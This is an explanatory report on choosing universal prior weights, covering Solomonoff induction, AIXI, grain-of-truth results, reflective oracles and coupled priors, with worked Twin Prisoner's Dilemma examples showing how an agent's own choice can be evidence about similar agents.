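# Choosing universal prior weights so that agents form sensible beliefs about agents like themselves

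## What is a universal prior, and what is being asked of it?

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. A universal prior gives a positive probability to every hypothesis in a very large class, usually one that includes everything a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known example in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction. His prior gives more weight to hypotheses that can be written as shorter programs. Marcus Hutter later based a theory of ideal decision-making on it.

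In most of that work, the hypotheses describe a world outside the agent. In newer theory, they can describe whole universes that contain the agent's own decision procedure and perhaps other agents like it. The central text is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google and several universities. With these hypotheses, the prior also determines the probability the agent assigns, before any experience, to another agent running the same decision procedure. That belief can determine whether the two cooperate. The problem is how to choose the weights so that the belief is sensible.

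### Agents, environments and universes

The formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from trial and reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward might come from a human supervisor.

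A policy is a rule that takes any history and returns a probability for each possible action. An environment takes a history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible percept. The environment includes everything outside the agent, including other agents. For a chess player, the opponent is part of the rule that turns moves into new positions. The agent seeks a policy with high expected reward, where later rewards count for less so that the sum over an endless future stays finite. The environment need not be simple or stable. It may react to events from long ago, and it may contain agents that are still learning.

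Meulemans and colleagues define a universe as a policy and an environment combined into a single probability distribution over histories, which generates both actions and percepts. If no history has probability zero, every universe splits into exactly one policy and one environment, so the two descriptions carry the same information about any single world. They differ in what the agent can be uncertain about. An agent with hypotheses about environments is treated as separate from everything it is uncertain about. Leike calls this the dualistic model and remarks that it suits a program playing chess or Go but often fails for agents in the real world, because the world also computes them.

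### Mixtures and updating

An agent that does not know which hypothesis is true can average over all of them. The result is its mixture: the probability of the next percept under each hypothesis, times the current weight of that hypothesis, summed over the class. When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a new weight:

new weight = old weight × (probability under the hypothesis) ÷ (probability under the mixture)

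Suppose an agent repeatedly meets a stranger who either cooperates or defects. The agent considers two hypotheses, that the stranger always cooperates and that the stranger tosses a fair coin each time, and gives each a weight of 1/2. The mixture gives cooperation a probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If the stranger cooperates, the weight of "always cooperates" rises to (1/2 × 1) ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. The next prediction is 5/6, and a second cooperation raises the weight to 4/5. A single defection would reduce that weight to zero permanently.

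Now suppose the stranger always defects. The agent left that hypothesis out, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Updating multiplies the weight, so it stays at zero. After the first defection the agent becomes certain of the coin hypothesis, and after a thousand more it still expects cooperation half the time. Leike describes a hypothesis with prior probability zero as refuted from the beginning, because no evidence can raise its probability.

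An agent with a mixture over universes follows the same procedure, except that it updates twice per step, first on its own action and then on the percept that follows. Its actions are therefore evidence about which universe it is in. If it has what Meulemans and colleagues call coupled beliefs, its actions are also evidence about other agents.

A small positive weight is a much milder handicap than zero. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, a standard theorem says that the mixture's predictions fall short of the true hypothesis's by an expected total of at most −log₂ w bits over all time, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, if the stranger always cooperates, w is 1/2 and the bound is one bit. The mixture gives n cooperations in a row probability 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the actual loss approaches one bit as n grows. For a true hypothesis with weight 2^(−1000), the loss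 could be as high as a thousand bits, which is finite but far too much for some purposes.

### Weights from program length

Solomonoff's weights are based on Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of the first ten billion digits of π. Sending them digit by digit takes about forty billion bits. A sender who knows that the receiver owns a computer can instead send one line containing a formula for π and the number of digits wanted. But more than three quarters of all strings of a given length cannot be described in a way that saves more than two bits. Bédard also proves a result relevant to agents and their copies, that the complexity of a pair of identical strings is only a constant more than that of one of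 them, because a program can produce the string once and then duplicate it.

The same measure applies to hypotheses. Write K(ν) for the length of the shortest program that specifies the hypothesis ν. The Solomonoff prior gives it the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets weight 2^(−K), which is the probability of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts about a thousand times less probable.

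Weights must add up to no more than one, but in Solomonoff's original version the sum over all programs for even a single string was infinite, as Bédard shows. Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin fixed this in the 1970s by admitting only programs that mark their own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. The four codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property, and their weights are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights of any such set, finite or infinite, add up to at most one.

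The usual defence of the Solomonoff prior is that it combines Occam's razor (prefer simple explanations) with a principle of Epicurus (discard no explanation that fits the facts). Part of the preference for simplicity is unavoidable. At most a thousand programs can each have a weight of one thousandth or more, so any prior over infinitely many programs must give nearly all of the long ones very little weight. But this argument does not determine the order among the first million or trillion programs, and it does not require the rate 2^(−K). Someone can therefore change the weights on particular universes and still have a universal prior.

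No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could search for the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits and print it. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. The Solomonoff prior is therefore an ideal that real systems can at best approximate.

### The reference machine

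Program length depends on the programming language. In the theory, the language is a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can simulate any other computer given the right interpreter). Two people who choose different reference machines assign different complexities to the same string, and so different weights to the same hypothesis.

The invariance theorem limits the disagreement. For any two suitable universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K measured on U and K measured on V differ by at most c for every string. The proof puts an interpreter for V, written for U, in front of the shortest program for the string on V. The combined program runs on U and prints the same string. It is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on the string. The same construction works in the other direction. Bédard gives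 the example of LISP and Python, where the shortest programs for a string can never differ in length by more than some fixed number of bits.

Changing the machine therefore multiplies or divides each prior weight by at most 2^c. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) accordingly treats the Solomonoff priors as a family whose members differ only by a multiplicative constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists customarily regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every choice.

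Leike is more cautious, because the constant can be large and rules out any guarantee about finite stretches of time that holds for every machine. Even a 100-bit interpreter, about as long as a dozen characters of text, allows two priors to disagree about a hypothesis by a factor of 2^100, or roughly 10^30.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions as well as to make predictions. Its hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. It weights them with the prior, updates on each percept, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected discounted reward under the weighted mixture. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard for what an unlimited reasoner would do. AIXI does not model itself, because its hypotheses cover only environments. Its hypotheses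 also exclude worlds that contain a second AIXI, because no program can approximate AIXI's behavior in this way.

### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case for beliefs about similar agents is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. These are the rewards to the agent, in the version that Meulemans and colleagues use:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
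|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

(The general theory keeps rewards between 0 and 1. Dividing these by three would achieve that without changing which policy is best.)

Suppose the agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, regardless of the agent's own choice. Cooperating then yields 2q on average, and defecting yields 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defection is better by one point for every value of q, which is why classical game theory recommends it. If the agent is instead sure that the other will make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 1, so cooperation is better by one point.

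In the thought experiment, the agent has conclusive proof that its opponent is a perfect copy. An agent that starts from a universal prior has no such proof. It assigns weights to universes in which the other agent runs the same policy and to universes in which the other runs a different one, and it updates those weights on its history. In a single round between strangers, that history may not have changed the weights, in which case the agent's beliefs about its opponent depend only on the prior.

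Exact copies are the extreme case of resemblance between agents. Meulemans and colleagues point to two more ordinary sources. Agents can share an origin, as when several AI systems are instances of one base model or organisms share genes. Agents with separate origins can also arrive at similar strategies because they face similar tasks.

### Four requirements

"Sensible beliefs about agents like oneself" is too vague to test a prior against, so this report splits it into four requirements. The list is the report's own and is not standard in the literature.

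1. Inclusion: the prior gives positive weight to universes that contain such agents.
2. Proportion: that weight is neither negligible nor dogmatic.
3. Independence from the machine: the resulting beliefs do not hang on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.
4. Correction: experience can move the beliefs when they are wrong.

Inclusion means that the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, with the agent in it. In game theory this condition is called the grain of truth, a name Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave it in 1993. If it holds, a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the agent's predictions of the whole future converge, with probability one, to the true universe's probabilities, even if that universe never settles into a stable pattern. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a planning agent derives its policy from its prior. Changing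 the weights may therefore change the policy, and with it the true universe that the weights have to cover.

A prior can satisfy inclusion and still be useless. If universes with similar agents start at 2^(−1000), the agent will eventually learn about them, but too late to help in a one-round game. A universal prior can also give some hypotheses too much weight, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows for AIXI. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a "dogmatic prior" under which the agent expects zero reward forever once it departs from that policy. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as its expected reward from doing so stays above some small threshold. The prior is still universal, since it gives every computable environment positive weight. A prior with the same fault could make an agent almost certain that everyone it meets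 is its copy. The agent would then cooperate with a stranger who always defects, and get a payoff of 0.

The choice of reference machine matters despite the invariance theorem, because the theorem covers complexity and prediction, while beliefs about similar agents also affect what an agent does. Leike and Hutter show that no equivalent theorem holds for AIXI's behaviour, and conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM" (universal Turing machine).

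Even for pure prediction, the choice of machine matters when data are scarce. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine on which the order is reversed. The usual reply is that the two priors converge as data accumulate, but this doesn't help with short sequences. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) grants that for any continuation of a short sequence, some machine will predict it, and recommends first giving the predictor a lot of earlier knowledge. That remedy could work for the twin problem too, if the earlier knowledge bears on how alike the two agents are. There is still no principled way to pick out the natural machines, though *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer.

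Learning theory guarantees the required correction for only part of the agent's beliefs. The guarantee covers on-path histories, which can occur under the policies the agents actually follow, but not off-path histories, which would need an action that nobody takes. Leike points out that, in general, an agent learns the value of its own policy but usually not the value of actions it never tries.

In the twin problem, the evidence may never correct the prior. An agent that defects in every round against a partner who does the same sees only mutual defection. The partner might have matched its cooperation, or might have defected anyway. The record so far has probability one under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor each round. After a million rounds, the ratio between them is still the one in the prior.

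## Can a universal prior include the agent that reasons with it?

Inclusion comes first among the four requirements because experience can't make up for its absence. It is hard to achieve because the policies the prior must cover depend on the prior itself. Finding a large class of policies that meets this requirement is what game theorists call the grain of truth problem.

### The regress

Suppose two agents play a game repeatedly, and each believes that the other's policy comes from some class P. Agent 1 averages over P and finds the best policy against this mixture. Agent 2's beliefs contain a grain of truth only if P includes that policy. If P lacks it, we can add it, but agent 2 then averages over a larger class, and its own best policy may now lie outside that class. Adding that policy changes agent 1's mixture, which may change agent 1's best policy, and so on. Collecting all the additions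 into one class need not end the process, because the best policy against that class may again lie outside it.

Some small classes of policies include the agents that reason with a prior over them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Policy π_t cooperates until round t or until the other agent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for ever. Once either agent has defected, every policy in this class keeps defecting, so defection is also the best reply. Before that, an agent does best to cooperate until it expects the other to defect soon enough, and then to defect. Whatever the agent's prior weights, this behaviour matches one of the policies π_t. Two such agents either cooperate for ever or both defect from some round onwards, and their prior weights help determine which.

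The example breaks if we add Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other's last move, to the class. The best policy is then no longer in the class, because offering cooperation again after a defection can now be worthwhile. Admitting every possible policy does not work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each a positive weight.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

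*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees what everyone did in each round, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, their forecasts of future play become accurate, and play eventually gets arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

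The players reach equilibrium because, once they predict each other well, each chooses the best reply to an almost correct prediction. This works even when the only equilibrium is random, as in matching pennies. In that game, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose with even odds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) calls the result particularly surprising because a Bayesian planner never needs to randomise, since some deterministic policy is always among its best.

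The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach or ensure that they correct mistaken beliefs about untried actions. It also assumes the grain of truth.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) shows that in many repeated games, if players have sufficiently diverse beliefs and each chooses the best policy given those beliefs, each will choose a policy that the other was certain would not occur.

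*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a simple case. Each player is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability in every round. Each therefore tracks how often the other has shown heads and responds to that frequency. But a player who responds to past play isn't using a fixed probability, so both players are certain of something false, and each is in effect certain that the other is less sophisticated.

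The general proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any deterministic policy of the player who wants the coins to match, the evil twin predicts that policy's next move and shows the opposite coin. If the player learned to predict the twin, it would see that it should play differently. So a player's policy is not optimal if its beliefs cover that policy's evil twin and it can learn to predict everything its beliefs cover. A class of policies tends to contain the twins if it is diverse enough to allow simple modifications of its members, such as swapping heads and tails. Nachbar concludes that in a large class of games, no beliefs can be learnable, diverse in this sense and consistent all at once. Beliefs are consistent if each player has a best reply among the policies the other considers possible. The result still holds if players settle for nearly best replies or are allowed to randomise.

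The most worrying case for a universal prior is the class of all policies that a computer with a random number generator can run. Nachbar's 1997 paper proved that this class is inconsistent, at least for players who care little about the future.

Foster and Young (2001) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. They add small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, to the payoffs. A rational player of matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected reward, which has probability zero after this change, so the players act deterministically. Anyone who predicted a deterministic opponent would exploit it, so the players cannot all predict correctly and play rationally. In these games they almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

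### AIXI and joint AIXI

Like Nachbar's players, AIXI has a policy more complex than anything it considers possible. The probabilities in its hypotheses are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate them from below with estimates that never fall. To choose an action, AIXI has to divide such quantities by one another and compare the results. But a ratio can fall when its denominator rises, and rising lower bounds on two numbers are not enough to determine which is larger. AIXI's policy is therefore harder to compute than the environments in its class, so none of them can contain a second AIXI. Replacing environments with universes does not solve this. Meulemans and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a universal prior over lower semicomputable universes is not lower semicomputable, for the same reasons.

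The most direct attempt to put AIXI inside its own model applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history, including actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls this agent joint AIXI and reports that researchers had usually assumed it would fail but had not proved it. Joint AIXI selects its actions by planning, which no hypothesis in its class can reproduce, so it has no guarantee of predicting those actions well. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and ask whether the agent still learns to predict its percepts.

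Joint AIXI can fail even in a very simple environment, where the reward copies the action bit. For some sequence of actions, the probability that its mixture assigns to the correct rewards up to time t goes to zero as t grows. Under AIXI's ordinary mixture, that probability never drops below a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI fails partly because each action shifts the weights, so a universe that contains the copying rule can lose weight by mispredicting the actions.

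At each step, the Solomonoff mixture loses some probability to programs that print nothing more. A partial repair is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, which makes the predictions correct in the limit in every deterministic environment. It is unknown whether this also works in environments with randomness. It is also unknown how joint AIXI behaves when it picks its own actions, since the harmful sequences are incomputable and the agent might never produce one.

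### Reflective oracles

Wyeth and Hutter think a better approach is to enlarge the class until the agent fits inside it, using a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). *Reflective Oracles* starts with two programs that play matching pennies and have access to each other's source code. If each program runs the other to predict its move, both loop forever. A halting oracle (an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program stops) does not help, because it does not cover programs that consult the oracle.

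A reflective oracle takes a program M and a number p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This last provision prevents the obvious paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

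- If x is less than 1/2, then 1 − x is greater than 1/2, and the oracle must always answer yes. That would make x equal to 1.
- If x is greater than 1/2, then 1 − x is less than 1/2, and the oracle must always answer no. That would make x equal to 0.
- If x is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle handles all such programs at once, including programs that query it about each other in a circle.

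An agent can use the oracle to plan. Suppose actions A and B have expected rewards V(A) and V(B), both between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. With rewards of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes A. If the rewards are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may pick either action at random.

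When two such agents play matching pennies, the oracle has to randomise. If the second player favoured heads, the first would always show heads, and then the second would always show tails. The only consistent answers give even odds for both players, which is the Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any one-round game, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

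### A class that contains its own reasoners

Leike and colleagues used these oracles to build the first large class of environments with a grain of truth. It contains every environment that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can generate. Some programs never produce an output, and for these the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so every program defines a complete probability distribution.

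The class includes all computable environments. Leike and colleagues argued that, for any lower semicomputable prior over the class, the Bayesian mixture is also in the class, and that a program with the oracle can carry out the best policy against that mixture. This stops the regress, because the oracle's answers already account for every program that consults it and the best replies are therefore in the class.

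A reflective oracle is far less powerful than it sounds. It cannot decide which programs halt, because its random answers remove too much information. Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate such an oracle in the limit, by producing guesses that converge but give no indication of how close they are. At stage k, the program has a table of rounded answers to the first k questions. It runs the programs those questions are about for k steps, checks the table for contradictions, and backtracks if it finds one. It never backtracks to the same stage infinitely often, so the table eventually settles.

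A grain of truth does not guarantee good play when the agents must also learn the rules of the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. They win two thirds and one third of the rounds, respectively. Either could do better, but both have dogmatic priors that make them believe any change of routine would bring zero reward from then on. So neither experiments, and they never reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. Such agents converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game, even one they don't know at the start.

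In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues filled a gap that the 2016 paper had left in the case Kalai and Lehrer studied, where the players know the game. The hard part was turning weights such as Solomonoff's into a mixture that belongs to the class. These weights add up to less than one, and a program can only approximate them from below. To predict the next action, the mixture has to divide by such a quantity, and the result can't in general be approximated from below. Their program instead divides by the oracle's completed version of the program's own probabilities. It needs its own source code to ask the oracle about itself, but it never has to run itself, so it does not loop.

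The resulting policy belongs to the class and assigns any behaviour at least the probability that each policy in the class gives it, multiplied by that policy's prior weight. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies with this policy. Contrary to what Leike and colleagues had supposed, the players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian.

Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the earlier impossibility results do not apply. Nachbar's theorem, as they state it, requires that for every randomising policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions the randomising policy gives more than some minimum probability. Their class does not meet this condition. One policy in it goes through a list of all programs, and in round t it asks the oracle what program t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere on the list,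 so at some point it takes an action that this policy would not. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers, which would require uncountably many games, and the class contains only countably many. The oracle can also adjust the probabilities of stuck programs until two actions have exactly equal value.

All this depends on the players consulting the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

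### From policies to universes

In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, each player knows its own policy and has independent beliefs about the others, so it cannot represent the possibility that another player's policy may resemble its own. Wyeth and colleagues also apply their class to Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. But Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, and the weight of a policy-environment pair is the product of the two weights.

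Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation and pose the problem for whole universes. They want a class that contains every computable universe and every universe made by placing one or more Bayesian agents, each with a universal prior over that same class, in a computable environment. They also want the class to contain as few incomputable universes as possible. They give two solutions.

One approach extends the work on reflective oracles. A program with access to the oracle generates both actions and percepts as a single string of bits. Meulemans and colleagues show that, for any lower semicomputable prior, some program in this class makes predictions whose total loss stays within the bound set by the prior weights. Another program in the class carries out the best policy under those predictions, so the class includes universes with any number of such agents.

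The other solution is new, and Meulemans and colleagues call it the reflective universal inductor (RUI). It is a mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. Each query tests whether the mixture gives a probability above p to the next bit being b. An oracle answers under the same rule as before, and may answer randomly only if the probability is exactly p. The definition is circular because the mixture depends on the programs, the programs on the oracle, and the oracle on the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a consistent solution exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior.

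A toy mixture of three programs shows how a mixture can consistently include a program that reasons about it. One program always prints 1 and has weight 0.4, and another always prints 0 and has weight 0.4. The third, a contrarian with weight 0.2, queries an oracle on whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then prints the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes, the contrarian prints 0 and the probability of 1 is only 0.4, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, the probability is 0.6, and the answer is wrong again. If it answers at random with even odds, the probability is exactly 0.5, and the random answer is legitimate. Unlike the earlier paradoxical program, a contrarian in a mixture does not always force a tie. If the first program had weight 0.6 and the second 0.2, the oracle could answer yes and be correct, because the probability of 1 would be 0.6 even with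 the contrarian printing 0.

The two constructions differ in several respects:

| | Reflective oracle | RUI |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does program M output 1 with probability above p? | Does the mixture give bit b probability above p? |
| **Programs that get stuck** | The oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | Their missing probability does not count |
| **Priors** | Agents can have different priors | All agents have the same prior |
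| **Queries** | No limit | A limit for each output bit, which the program sets before its first query |
| **Planning** | Exact, over an infinite future | Approximate, over a finite horizon that can grow |

The limit on queries does little harm in the long run. An RUI agent that keeps extending its horizon and reducing its errors eventually chooses actions that are near-optimal according to its own beliefs, although an agent with a fixed horizon can fail to do so.

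The treatment of stuck programs matters more for beliefs about similar agents. Wyeth and colleagues point out that, with a suitable choice of oracle, a program that never outputs anything can represent any probability distribution. That distribution's contribution to the mixture then has nothing to do with its complexity. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the predictions still converge, and the bound on total loss still holds, in any universe whose own program does not get stuck. That is enough for an agent with a long history, but an agent playing a single round against a stranger has only its prior to rely on, so part of its forecast may be an artefact of the oracle.

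The RUI avoids this, but it assumes that all agents share a prior. Sharing a prior already makes agents alike in an important way, so a theory of how agents should judge their similarity ideally wouldn't assume it. The reflective oracle is the more natural choice for studying what happens when agents with different priors meet.

### Every universal prior passes

Both existence theorems cover all lower semicomputable universal priors, including the Solomonoff prior, the prior obtained by dividing the weights of a thousand chosen programs by 2^1000, and the dogmatic priors in the matching pennies example. Changing the weights changes the agents' policies, and so the universe that the prior has to cover. But with a reflective oracle the new policies are already in the class, and with the RUI a new oracle gives a new class that contains them. Inclusion is therefore possible with any of these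 priors, so it is no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

The weights alone may not determine an agent's beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues mention that its predictions also depend on how one encodes actions and percepts as bits. The choice of oracle matters too. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each has to pick a side of the road. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria. The theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues implies that the same two driver programs keep left with one reflective oracle and right with another.

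For the RUI, Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given prior allows more than one solution. The toy mixture suggests how it could, if we replace the contrarian with a conformist of the same weight. The conformist prints 1 if the oracle says that 1 has a probability above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If 1 means "the other agent cooperates", the conformist is an agent that cooperates when it expects cooperation. The same weights then allow three consistent solutions. If the oracle answers yes, the mixture predicts cooperation with probability 0.6, which makes the answer correct. If it answers no, the probability is 0.4, which makes that answer correct too. The oracle can also answer at random with even odds, which gives a probability of 0.5.

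## How can an agent's own choice be evidence about what others will do?

In a single round of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, neither agent's move can affect the other's, but an agent may still learn something about its twin by choosing. If it does not know in advance what its own policy will do, it learns something about that policy when it discovers that it cooperates, and so about anyone who might share the policy. Meulemans and colleagues explain this with Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, under which two things can be correlated without influencing each other because they share a cause. An agent that is unsure what the common cause is can learn about it from its own behaviour.

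### Updating on an action

An agent with a mixture over universes updates on its own action before it updates on the percept. Bayes' rule has the same form in both cases. For the action, it is:

weight after action = weight before × (probability of the action under the universe) ÷ (probability of the action under the mixture)

Both probabilities depend on the history so far. The agent then predicts the percept with the new weights, which take the action into account. To plan, it does this calculation for every possible action and compares the expected rewards.

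Suppose the agent considers only two policies for a one-round game, cooperating and defecting, and gives the four possible universes these weights:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before choosing, the agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability 0.5. If it considers cooperating, the two universes in the bottom row get weight zero, because they rule out that action. The mixture gave cooperation a probability of 0.5, so the remaining weights become 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 and 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. If the agent considers defecting, it thinks the other will cooperate with probability 0.2, so defecting has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the agent therefore cooperates.

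The agent's move is evidence about the other agent's move because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in. None of the four universes contains a causal link between the two moves. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

If the moves match with probability m whichever action the agent takes, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so the agent cooperates when m exceeds 3/4. With these payoffs, a tendency to act alike is not enough unless cooperating raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than 1/2. In the example, that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

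The rule is undefined when the mixture gives an action probability zero, because the agent would have to divide by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the mixture to give every history nonzero probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition.

But the agent's choice can depend on how the prior divides a small amount of weight, and a long run of mutual defection would never test that division. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that both will defect, which makes defecting worth 1. The other 2% of the weight is on universes where it cooperates. Cooperating is worth 1.5 if the other agent also cooperates in three quarters of that 2%, but only 0.5 if it does so in one quarter.

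### Coupled and decoupled priors

Since a universe consists of a policy π and an environment ν, a prior over universes is also a joint prior over pairs, w(π, ν). Adding up the weights of all pairs that contain π gives the policy's own weight, w(π), and w(ν) comes from the same sum for the environment. A prior is decoupled if w(π, ν) = w(π) × w(ν) for every pair. Otherwise it is coupled. In the example, each policy and each environment has a total weight of 0.5, so a decoupled prior would give each universe 0.25. (Formally, each policy also needs a tiny chance of taking the other action, so that every universe splits in only one way.)

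Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling of a particular universe by its degree of functional similarity:

S = log₂ [w(π, ν) ÷ (w(π) × w(ν))]

For the universes where the moves match, S is log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.68 bits. For the others, it is log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25), or about −1.32 bits. The average, weighted by the prior, is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits. This average is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much the agent would learn about one by finding out the other. It is zero only if the prior is decoupled.

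S is also the difference between the two priors' bounds on total prediction loss when the agents match. In the example, the bound is −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits for the coupled prior and 2 bits for the decoupled prior. If the agents don't match, the coupled prior's bound is worse, at 3.32 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the coupled prior predicts at least as well on average, but they take that average using the coupled prior's own weights, so the result cannot show that those weights are right.

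Despite its name, S measures statistical dependence, which need not come from similarity. If we swap the weights in the example, so that mismatches get 0.4 each and matches 0.1, the mutual information is still 0.28 bits. But cooperating is now evidence that the other agent will defect, so cooperating is worth 0.4 and defecting is worth 2.6. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a prior could couple dissimilar policies, but they keep the name because they are mainly interested in priors that reflect similarity.

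Two agents' policies can also be strongly coupled without their actions being correlated. For example, a prior could include a third policy, tossing a private coin, and give a weight of 1/2 to the universe where both agents toss coins and 1/8 to each of the four universes where neither does. An agent that learned it was a coin-tosser would know that the other was one too, and the mutual information between their policies is one bit. Yet the other cooperates half the time whatever the agent does, so the agent's move is no evidence about the other's. For the choice to be evidence, the two policies must be alike in a way that affects which action they take.

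Meulemans and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.17) that, with a decoupled prior, an agent that plans optimally behaves exactly like a standard Bayesian agent with hypotheses about environments only. An action multiplies the weight of each policy-environment pair by a factor that depends only on the policy, and a percept multiplies it by a factor that depends only on the environment. Weights that start as products of a policy weight and an environment weight therefore remain products, and nothing the agent learns about itself changes its beliefs about the world. In the example, if each pair has weight 0.25, the agent expects the other agent to cooperate with probability 0.5 whichever action it takes itself, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2.

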